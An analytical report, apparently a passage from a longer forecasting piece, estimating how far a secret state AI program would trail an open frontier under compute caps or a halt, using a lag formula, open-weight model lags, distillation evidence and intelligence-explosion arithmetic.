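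The need for experiments could also help the hidden program, because it could copy methods that others had already tested and put a larger share of its compute into training. R compares total research compute, but what a developer can build depends more directly on its largest training run. If open developers put a tenth of their research compute into their largest runs and the hidden program put in half, the ratio between those runs would be 20 instead of 100. At a = 3, the lag under a cap would fall from 4.2 years to 2.7. It is unclear whether a real program could cut its experiments that much.

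AI systems that do AI research make it even less realistic to treat a as constant. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Suppose a twofold speed-up went entirely into algorithms, raising the frontier's a from 3 to 9. If every new method reached the hidden program, its lag under a cap at R = 100 would settle at 2.1 years instead of 4.2. If its own a stayed at 3, it would fall behind by a further half year every year.

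A hidden program would probably get less of this speed-up from its own AI systems, because it would have fewer chips to run them on. It might also be short of researchers. *The Closing Window* argues that so few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier that a government might struggle to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing. The formula has no term for staff, so a weak team would appear as a longer delay before the program got a published method to work, or as a lower value of a if it had to invent methods itself.

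Secrecy can also waste compute, and this loss is easier to include. If concealment left half of the program's chips idle, R would double, adding 7.6 months to the lag at a = 3. Wear would add to the lag more gradually. If the program lost 13 percent of its chips a year while declared data centers replaced theirs, the lag under a cap would grow by about six and a half weeks a year. Both effects are small compared with the uncertainty about a.

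The formula applies only to a program that trains its own models. *The Closing Window* points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the parameters of the best openly released models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary disk. If a developer published a frontier model, or someone stole one, the program's lag for that model's capabilities would fall almost to zero, whatever the values of R and a.

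## What do developers with less compute show about the lag?

Nobody has measured the lag of a hidden program, but some developers have competed for years against companies with far more computing power. Most are Chinese, and many publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best of them have recently trailed by three to seven months, or by up to ten months on tests whose questions they could not have seen. They have roughly a tenth of the compute, for which the lag formula predicts a lag of seven to ten months. The formula therefore seems about right, though its estimate may be slightly too high. But these developers have had help that a hidden program would mostly lack.

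Analysts call Anthropic, OpenAI and Google "closed" developers because the companies keep their models' parameters private, but in a comparison with a hidden program, these companies are the open frontier.

### How far behind they are

The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) placed models on an index designed for comparisons over time and found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight models were also a few months behind on the day their parameters came out. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

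Chinese models, open or not, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that period was American. In SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, which combines four tests into one score, China's DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, scored 94.1 points, almost matching the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier.

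The lag in cybersecurity is somewhat longer than Raschka's three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, in the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model did as well on short, specific tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. But AI research is more like the long task than the short ones, so the longer lag may be more relevant to a hidden program.

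These lags are short enough that followers can already do real harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

### Why the shortest figures are probably too short

Raschka dates only the highest score that an open-weight model has reached. Open-weight models passed slightly lower scores only when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, but closed models had passed those scores no later than they reached the highest one. The lag for the lower scores was therefore at least as long, and often longer.

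On Epoch AI's capability index, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 has two correct lag figures, depending on which score is used for comparison. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed that score more than eight months later, in April 2026. But Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed only five months earlier.

Epoch found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four months and 8 points in early 2026, but the four-month figure also looks low when the points are converted to time. The frontier has gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so 8 points is almost seven months of progress. An earlier estimate of three months and about 7 points looks low too, since 7 points at that rate is six months.

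Release dates can also hide part of the lag. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader keeps its best model private for three months, its release dates make it look three months less advanced than it is.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 tests, nine public and eight private. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, where developers could not train on the questions. This suggests that public tests understate the lag by about four months, but the private tests may also measure different skills, which could explain some of the difference.

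Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, estimates in *What comes next with open models* that the gap has been six to 18 months throughout its history, a longer range still. He also writes in *My bets on open models mid 2026* that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. Although his range is a judgement rather than a measurement, it is a reason not to plan around the three-month figure. About seven months is a better summary of the whole record.

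### Three ways to make up for a tenfold gap

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks how companies with a tenth of the compute stay so close. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so at least one of the two spent less than a twentieth of what Anthropic did.

A follower can try to invent better methods than the leader's, copy the leader's methods, or train on the output of the leader's models. Ho judges all three by whether they help the follower more than the leader. If a new method makes both twice as efficient, a tenfold gap between them doesn't change.

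Invention probably doesn't pass this test. A shortage of compute pushes companies to be efficient, and DeepSeek has produced some notable methods. A company with small training runs can also take more risks, because a failed run costs it less. But trying out ideas takes compute, and richer companies can outbid the others for researchers. By Ho's figures, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, neither of them short of compute, came up with the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models.

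Copying works better, and it can be quick. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design came fairly close to reproducing it, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. Its version scored about 80 percent on a standard measure, compared with 90 percent for the original, and used roughly half the compute. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model, sometimes with several times less training compute.

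Even so, Ho doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap. A company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model with it. In the lag formula, this three-month diffusion delay adds between one and two months to the lag. Leaders also copy followers, and more easily when the followers publish their work. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their research compute on experiments, which they presumably would not do if copying could replace experiments.

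### Learning from a rival's model

Ho finds the third approach, distillation, the most promising. The word originally meant training a smaller model on all the probabilities that a larger one assigns to possible outputs, but developers also use it for training on only the larger model's finished text.

DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests science.

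| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model uses about a twenty-fifth as many parameters per token as R1. It scores 86 percent as high as R1 on MATH but less than half as high on GPQA, where random guessing gives 25 percent. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude, but reduced the compute needed to reach a given GPQA score only severalfold.

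A broad set of skills is harder to transfer than one kind of mathematics. The best evidence Ho could find is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but other parts of its training also contributed, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the mini models do noticeably worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

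Distillation needs little data. The R1 experiment used 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and if its account is right, MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens.

Even with distillation, a follower still needs the compute and training environments for large-scale reinforcement learning, which is usually necessary for reasoning well on many kinds of problems. A leader can also limit distillation by withholding its best model or selling it only to chosen customers. Overall, Ho tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it, though he doesn't rule out that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could close it.

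In August 2025, Epoch AI found that small models running on a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could match the frontier models of six to 12 months earlier. Again, the real lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models for particular tests. The finding also covers only running a finished model, and training one takes far more than a single gaming chip. Developers of recent open-weight models use about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, which means the models need less compute to run but more to train.

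### How well does the formula do?

The version of the formula for a fixed stock of chips does not fit these companies, because they keep buying and renting more. If both sides' compute grows at the same rate, the ratio R stays constant and so does the lag, at

L = ln R / (ln c + ln a)

when improvements reach both sides at once. As before, c is the yearly growth factor of frontier compute and a is the rate of algorithmic progress. With c = 5 and a tenfold ratio, the lag is ln 10 / ln 15, or about 10 months, at a = 3. At a = 10 it is ln 10 / ln 50, or about seven months.

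Ten is only one possible value for R. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, about seven times China's share. The gap between individual training runs is larger. Epoch AI estimates that several leading Chinese models of 2025 each took between 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its estimate for GPT-5, which is speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 15 times as much.

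| What the ratio compares | Ratio | Predicted lag at a = 3 | Predicted lag at a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in the United States and China | 7 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Spending by leading and following companies | 10 | 10 months | 7 months |
| Training compute of GPT-5 and Chinese models | 15 | 12 months | 8 months |

The average Chinese lag of seven months fits the right-hand column well. At a = 3, every prediction is too long to match that average, although the first two predictions are close to the lag of eight to ten months on private tests.

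This check can't fully confirm that algorithms improve 10-fold a year, because it is partly circular. The 10-fold estimate rests largely on how quickly later models matched earlier ones with less compute, and many of those later models came from the same Chinese companies. Some of these companies probably also trained their models on rivals' outputs, so the estimate already includes part of the benefit of distillation.

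The slower rate could still be right if distillation accounts for the difference. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three, the ratio of 10 falls to 3.3, and the predicted lag at a = 3 falls from 10 months to five. With no distillation and a = 10, the predicted lag is seven months. The observed lags aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The answer hardly matters for companies that can use their rivals' models, but it matters a great deal for a hidden program that can't.

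The formula also predicts that a constant ratio produces a constant lag, and this seems to hold. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese companies has not changed much. To keep the gap constant, the Chinese companies' compute must grow quickly, because the leaders' compute is growing quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the growth of Anthropic's spending on compute at fourfold a year. Lambert was surprised that the leaders' greater compute had not produced a growing margin. This may be because the lag follows the logarithm of the ratio. If the ratio had risen from 10 to 15, the lag would have grown by less than two months, which would be hard to notice in a series that jumps between two months and six.

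Kimi K2.5 caught up with Grok 4 despite a much larger compute disadvantage, but this probably reflects Grok 4's wasted compute more than what a follower can do with a hundredth of the leader's compute. Kimi K2.5, trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, passed Grok 4's score on Epoch AI's index six and a half months after Grok 4 came out. Grok 4 had taken 86 times as much compute, for which the formula predicts a lag of 14 to 20 months. Ho thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, and OpenAI's o3, which came out three months before Grok 4, had almost the same score.

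### What a hidden program would lack

Chinese and open-weight developers work in the open. They can hire researchers who have worked elsewhere, publish their models and learn from what others do with them, rent chips, and ask a frontier model as many questions as they can pay for. Secrecy would restrict all of this to some degree, and an agreement might restrict it further.

The loss of distillation is the easiest to quantify. Under a cap on the frontier's compute, a method that cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of three shortens its lag by ln 3 / ln a years. That is exactly one year at a = 3 and almost six months at a = 10. Distillation might also help a program with a hundredth of the frontier's compute less than it helps companies with a tenth. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its broad range of capabilities.

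Suppose, though, that a hidden program somehow kept every advantage that Chinese companies have. The lag is proportional to ln R, so going from a tenfold ratio to a hundredfold one would double it from seven months to 14. A cap would then slow the frontier, so covering the same distance would take about two years at a = 10 and almost three at a = 3. These figures are close to the formula's estimate of two to four years, and they are on the optimistic side for the program.

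None of these companies has had its stock of chips stop growing, so their record cannot test the formula's prediction that such a developer falls further behind every year if the frontier keeps growing. Export controls may bring some of them closer to that position. American companies are building data centers with millions of chips, and Ho thinks the compute gap with China could widen in the near term. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening. If the compute ratio rises well above 10, the lag of Chinese models over the next few years will be a much better test of the prediction.

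## How fast could a hidden program advance if the open frontier were halted?

A halt would cut off a hidden program's best source of new methods. Relying on its own research, the program would probably advance much more slowly than one that can copy the open frontier. The AI Futures Project's forecast of more than a decade before an intelligence explosion is therefore believable, but it depends on the halt starting before AI systems can do most AI research themselves. In its latest estimates, the group finds that AI systems could reach that point as early as 2027.

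### Nothing left to copy

On the day of a halt, a hidden program may already have every published method. If it does, and it has a hundredth of the frontier's effective compute, the whole gap comes from its chips, and the program can close it only with methods that nobody has published yet. Open developers would keep finding such methods for it under a cap on compute, but under a complete halt the program would have to find them itself.

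The time to catch up is still ln R / ln a, but a is now the yearly progress the program makes alone. Closing a hundredfold gap takes 4.2 years at threefold progress a year, 11 years at 1.5-fold and 25 years at 1.2-fold.

A halt may also stop new models without stopping new research. Under Plan A, companies must publish all their research, and governments then decide which methods are too dangerous to use. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that this would build up a stock of banned methods, which anyone willing to break the rules could adopt almost instantly. A hidden program is already breaking the rules, so it could use them. If open developers stop building better models but keep publishing ways to build them, the program still has plenty to copy, and the shorter catch-up times of two to four years are more realistic.

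### The Plan A forecast

The most detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Open developers only pause, resuming training in January 2030 under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. They then advance mainly by adding chips, so a hidden program gets few new algorithms from them. *AI 2040* recommends these policies but presents their effects, including the hidden program's slow progress, as predictions.

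Astral Codex Ten reports a forecast of more than a decade for a program with 1.5 percent of the world's compute. The Chinese program in one branch of the scenario has a sixth as much. A reader of that branch worked out that the program would match top human experts at virtually all tasks in about 2043 and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in about 2044. The authors don't expect the program to survive that long. They think lie detectors and better auditing technology would make everyone very confident by 2040 that no hidden program existed.

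*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which announced the scenario, puts superintelligence in 2030 if the two governments had done nothing, so the pause starts about a year before superintelligence would have arrived. The same reader could not understand why a hidden program would take more than ten years to do that one year of work, especially when it could read almost all of the world's AI research, or why it would start with weaker AI than the whole world would soon be using.

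One of the authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the hidden program has 200 times less of it than declared AI research, which uses 100 million H100-equivalents in the scenario. The authors rely on chips partly to limit what leaks through public research, since publishing everything reveals less when there is less to publish.

If a hidden program could steal a frontier model, or train its own on a frontier model's outputs (distillation), it would not have to start from behind. Larsen (2026) lists both as open problems in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after the scenario. He wants better ways to limit what a program can gain from distillation, and he asks whether anyone could tell early on that they had made theft of model weights impossible. He also says that members of the team had different intuitions about hidden programs while they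 were writing, and that they remain substantially uncertain.

### Does less compute make the work ten times slower?

We can test the reply with an estimate from Larsen's group. Their best guess is that an intelligence explosion would take six times as long with a tenth of the research compute, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relation holds for larger reductions, an explosion that would take one year in an open race would take a program with fewer chips the number of years shown below.

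| Compute relative to the open race | Low end (3.5) | Best guess (6) | High end (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 3.5 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| A thirtieth | 6 years | 14 years | 22 years |
| A two-hundredth | 18 years | 62 years | 120 years |

On these figures, a program with a two-hundredth of the compute would need 62 years, so the forecast of 14 years for the Chinese program looks surprisingly fast. The likely explanation is that the ratio of 200 wrongly compares the program with all the AI research in the world, when in an open race one company would probably get there first using only its own chips. A delay of 14 years fits a ratio of about 30, which would put the leading company at 15 million H100-equivalents. That is 15 percent of the scenario's research compute, a believable share for a leader.

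The authors' reply is coherent, and the reader's intuition that ten years is far too long for one year of work is probably wrong. The forecast is still uncertain. Even with the ratio fixed at 30, Larsen's interval allows six to 22 years, and nobody has tested the relation over such a range. Davidson extends it much further in the other direction, toward more compute. He takes the group's estimate as a fivefold change in speed for each tenfold change in compute, and calculates that an explosion starting in 2040 would run about 600 times faster than one in 2030, because declared compute would have grown about 10,000-fold by then.

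### What 1.7-fold a year would mean

There is also a cruder check. Suppose the hidden program has to make up the full 200-fold ratio with better algorithms, and takes exactly ten years. Its algorithms must then improve each year by a factor of

200^(1/10) ≈ 1.7

This is slow compared with the threefold and 10-fold rates that researchers have estimated for the whole field. It is below even the low end of a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which Epoch AI lists as threefold a year with a range from 2 to 40. The decade forecast therefore implies that a hidden program would advance much more slowly than the field has.

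The comparison is rough, mainly because an intelligence explosion may require more or less effective compute than all declared research had in 2029. If it requires only as much as one company with 15 million H100-equivalents had, the required rate of progress falls to 1.4-fold a year. If it requires ten times as much as the whole declared world had, the rate rises to 2.1-fold. A program that lost 13 percent of its chips to wear each year would need almost twofold progress a year. Progress would also be uneven, because better AI would speed it up in later years.

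Aaron Scher's gut estimate is that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would progress at perhaps a third of the current rate. On a logarithmic scale, a third of threefold annual progress is 1.4-fold a year, and a third of 10-fold is 2.2-fold. This is almost the same as the range of 1.4 to 2.1 for a small secret team, but Scher's estimate is for everyone else in the field working together, with all their chips. A hidden program would have a small part of that workforce, so 1.7-fold a year looks like a high estimate for it until AI can do the research.

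One of the scenario's authors has imagined even slower progress. In his sketch, the world dismantles its chip industry in 2030, and a hidden program with 100,000 chips makes its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient by 2040, a gain of 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year. Even this pace worries him, because the program would by then be only a few years from fully automating AI research.

### Does research need many chips?

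In their reply, the authors assume that a chip shortage slows research as well as making models smaller. The best evidence against this is Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 innovations used to pre-train two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate how much computation the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

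Many of the innovations needed little computation. The team that invented the Transformer used one machine with eight P100 chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. All the training runs in their paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, which a hidden program with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do in one second. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these did need many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training between chips, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

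Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap. About half needed no more than eight H100s, and about half needed no more computation than it took to train GPT-2. By Scher's reading of the same data, about two thirds used less computing power than 16 H100s provide. His draft treaty would leave groups of chips up to that size unmonitored. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

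The study counts only part of the compute that research takes, so it doesn't by itself undermine the Plan A forecast, even though the program in the scenario has 500,000 H100-equivalents and not 16. The study includes the experiments reported in the paper announcing an idea, but not the failed ideas and abandoned attempts that came before it. It also leaves out most of the later checks that an idea still helps in a large model, which often take far more compute than the original experiments. It doesn't cover post-training or anything that companies keep secret.

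Companies' spending suggests that these costs are large, since final training runs take only a small share of their research compute and much of the rest goes to experiments. A company short of chips probably wouldn't spend so much on experiments if a few dozen H100s were enough. Anson Ho gives reasoning training as an example. Someone working with small models could have had the idea, and perhaps someone did, but they could not have found out whether it worked without a large model.

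Developing innovations also takes increasing computing power. Among innovations that took significant computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the hardware used became about 2.1 times as powerful each year. If both trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A program with 100,000 H100-equivalents could still manage that easily. But if the hardware trend then continued, a typical innovation would need the program's entire stock by about 2034. The trend might not continue, since researchers use more chips partly because they have more. Barnett expects people with few chips to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and look for different kinds of ideas.

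A shortage of chips would limit how many new methods a hidden program could test. Suppose a convincing test takes 10^25 FLOP, about twice the training compute of the leading Chinese models of 2025. A program with 100,000 H100-equivalents could run about 60 such tests a year if it used half its chips for experiments, and one with 500,000 could run about 300. The declared researchers in the scenario could run about 60,000 a year with half of their 100 million H100-equivalents. The hidden program could still do serious research, but it would have to be much better at guessing which ideas will work.

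This supports a middle view. A shortage of chips would not prevent a hidden program from having good ideas, and its algorithms would still improve if a halt left it with hundreds of thousands of chips. The shortage would mostly affect testing at scale, where many promising ideas fail. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts a similar effect for open developers, who may find it harder to run experiments and discover better algorithms if their compute grows more slowly. Larsen considers the question open and wants someone to find out how much software progress would slow if governments limited only the large experiments.

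### What automated researchers would change

Human researchers are scarce, and a program can't make more of them by improving its algorithms. But if a better algorithm lets it run twice as many copies of an AI researcher on the same chips, the extra copies can help find the next improvement, and this feedback could make even a fixed stock of chips dangerous.

Whether a hidden program's progress speeds up or dies away depends on the returns to research effort, which economists and forecasters usually express as a number r. Each doubling of all the research effort so far multiplies the efficiency of algorithms by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

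Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency. To double its total effort again, the program needs twice as much work as for the previous doubling, but it has 2^r times as many researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, then

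| Returns to effort (r) | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Total gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.2 years | 2.3 years | 30 years | 128-fold |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | 1,024-fold |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 3.3 years | 33,000-fold |

Above 1, progress gets faster and faster until it reaches some limit that the model leaves out. Below 1, it slows down.

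Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so they don't settle whether it is above or below 1. In Epoch AI's review, Ho describes two errors that bias the estimates in opposite directions. Most of them are based on algorithms improving threefold a year. If the true rate is nearer tenfold, past research was more productive than that figure implies, and r should be higher. But some old inventions save more compute at larger scales, so training ever larger models produced gains that the estimates wrongly count as results of research. This makes r look too high.

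The second error is especially relevant to a hidden program, whose training runs can't keep growing. Ho leans towards thinking that compute will be a strong bottleneck and that automated research won't set off an explosion, although he doesn't rule one out. He puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year at about 15 percent. The chance must be lower for a program with few chips.

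Running the AI researchers would also take chips away from their experiments. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how much compute they use to make AI more capable. They count both experiments and the company's internal use of AI models to help with that work. An open company can buy more chips for both, but a hidden program would have to split the chips it has between them.

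How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a program uses half its chips to run AI researchers and half for experiments, then finds a way to run each researcher on a tenth of the compute. It now has 10 times as many researchers, but the same number of chips for experiments. If thinking can fully replace experiments, research could go several times faster. If the two matter equally and each can partly make up for a shortage of the other, research speeds up by the square root of 10, or about threefold. If every idea needs a test of a fixed size, extra researchers only add to the ideas waiting to be tested. A method that also cut the compute needed for experiments tenfold would ease the problem, but the most important tests are often large.

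Larsen estimates that an explosion would be six times slower with a tenth of the compute. That is close to one extreme, in which research speed is proportional to compute and the explosion would be 10 times slower. One would expect a figure somewhat below 10 if many AI researchers working at the same time partly duplicated each other's work. Larsen says most of the group's uncertainty about the sixfold estimate comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

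### Why the starting date matters

With returns above 1, the first few doublings take most of the time. In the table's last row, the first two would take half the total time, however many followed. The Chinese program in Plan A follows a similar course. By the reader's estimate, it takes about 13 years to match top human experts and only one more to reach superintelligence. Inspectors who measured its progress after ten years might see little cause for alarm.

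A program that began with much better AI could therefore skip most of the wait. The scenario's agreement takes effect about a year before AI can automate coding. One author says hidden programs look manageable if the agreement starts then, and even more so if it starts earlier. He worries much more about them if it starts deep into an intelligence explosion.

That was in July 2026. By November, Lifland and colleagues had moved their forecasts to much earlier dates. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a good deal. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. They also now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will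 beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research changed the forecasters' minds most. They take it to mean that AI has already sped up progress there to 70 percent above its historical rate. Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 percent chance. They checked the new date in several ways. Simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. The exact months deserve little weight because they wrote the update quickly and describe their explanation of why the model had been wrong as highly preliminary.

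Even so, the decade forecast probably wouldn't apply to a deal that took effect in 2030. By then open developers would have had automated researchers for two years or more, and a state might have them too. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal its training recipe, and perhaps the model itself.

A shortage of chips would still slow the hidden program. If a leading company needed three months to get from expert-level AI to superintelligence, Larsen's best guess is that a program with a thirtieth of the company's compute would need about three and a half years. The three months are only an assumption, but if they are right, delaying an agreement until after automation would cut its protection from 14 years to under four, with the same number of hidden chips. Tripling the number of hidden chips under an agreement that began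 before automation would cut it only to about six years.

A drawback of an early halt is that governments would know less about what they had stopped. But the earlier the halt, the longer a hidden program would clearly take.

### A shadow project

Some people object to a halt because, after ten years without frontier research, nobody outside a hidden program would know what 100,000 chips and a decade of work could produce. One proposal is for the international authorities to run a "shadow" project, in which a closely supervised team tries to build what a hidden program might be building. The team would use only as many chips as inspectors think they could have missed, and its progress would serve as a warning.

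Scher has mixed feelings about the shadow project. Sometimes he sees it as good people chasing a ghost off a cliff, because the project would itself develop the AI that the agreement exists to prevent. He argues that if international supervision could make this safe, the world could supervise everyone and would not need a halt. At other times he sees the project as ordinary security testing, in which an organisation hires people to attack its own systems. He is also uneasy about knowing nothing, particularly as the years pass and the range of possible outcomes widens. He takes no firm position and would leave the decision to the agreement's negotiators.

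The shadow project would have trouble giving a reliable answer even if it were safe. Scher's own guess for the number of hidden chips ranges from 10,000 to 500,000. By Larsen's relation, that 50-fold range implies about a 20-fold difference in the speed of automated research. A cautious authority would choose the top of the range, which is also the most dangerous choice. The result would show only how one team had fared, and a hidden team might have better luck or different ideas. Any method that leaked from the shadow project would help the real hidden program, which would have nobody else to copy under a complete halt.

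Governments could learn some of the same things more safely, and before any halt. Ho suggests studying how software progress changes when researchers are short of compute. Several teams could work on the same problem with small models, each team with a tenth as many chips as the one before. Comparing their progress would directly test the sixfold figure that the decade forecast largely depends on.

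## Do falling compute requirements wear out a fixed limit?

A fixed limit on compute wears out if its purpose is to keep everyone below a particular capability, because better methods reduce the compute that capability requires until it fits under the limit. The largest known training run in mid-2026 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers capped at 10^24 FLOP could probably match what a run of that size achieves with today's methods in three to ten years. If the open frontier and a hidden program both get every improvement, however, the hidden program stays the same number of years behind, while the difference in capability shrinks on some measures and not on others.

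### Cheaper training helps the leader too

Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers with fixed budgets: a large company that advances the frontier, a smaller company and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some capability X. As training gets more efficient, the large company reaches X, then the smaller one, and finally the individual. By then the large company is far beyond X, because every improvement that helped the individual also helped the large company. More people have access to X, but the three developers are still in the same order.

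This is why, under the lag formula, a hidden program stays a constant number of years behind a capped frontier. But the time until the program reaches any fixed capability eventually shrinks to zero.

All this assumes a cap that leaves the frontier well ahead of the hidden program. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, legal developers would instead fall behind. A program with 100,000 H100-equivalents could put 350 times as much compute into a 100-day run, so at a = 3 legal developers' new models would be about five years behind the program's best. People could still use the larger models from before the agreement, and the program would have to overtake those first. A very low cap therefore delays dangerous capabilities among developers who comply, but lets a hidden program take the lead.

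The value of a lead depends on the danger. Pilz and colleagues hope that leaders could use their better models for defence, for example to find holes in software before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this works everywhere, because a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. They also think a joint pause by developers is likely to work only while few others can build dangerous models. A long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and even that might fail.

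The lead in capability can also shrink. Computers have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the best developer has almost nothing left to gain there and the others have caught up. If general AI has a similar ceiling, or if returns to compute diminish quickly enough, falling compute requirements would close the gap.

### Do diminishing returns close the gap?

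Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they do. They compare the best models with a "meek" one whose developer never spends more than $1,000 on training, enough for about 10^20 FLOP at the start. Better hardware and algorithms increase what both developers get for a dollar 3.9-fold a year. The leader also spends 3.6 times as much each year as the year before. Loss falls with effective compute C as

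L(C) = 1,070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

where 1.7 is the loss that no model can remove.

The two developers start level. With these numbers, the leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after 20, because the leader has little left to gain while the follower keeps improving. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. Using an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years.

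The exponent matters as much for a hidden program. In the earlier example of a frontier that starts with 100 times the program's compute and keeps growing, the gap in loss widens for about eight years under Kaplan and colleagues' power law, but for about nine months under the newer law.

But a small gap in loss isn't necessarily trivial. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to read to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5 percent chance of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak and about 220 after 20 years, which is still only a long paragraph.

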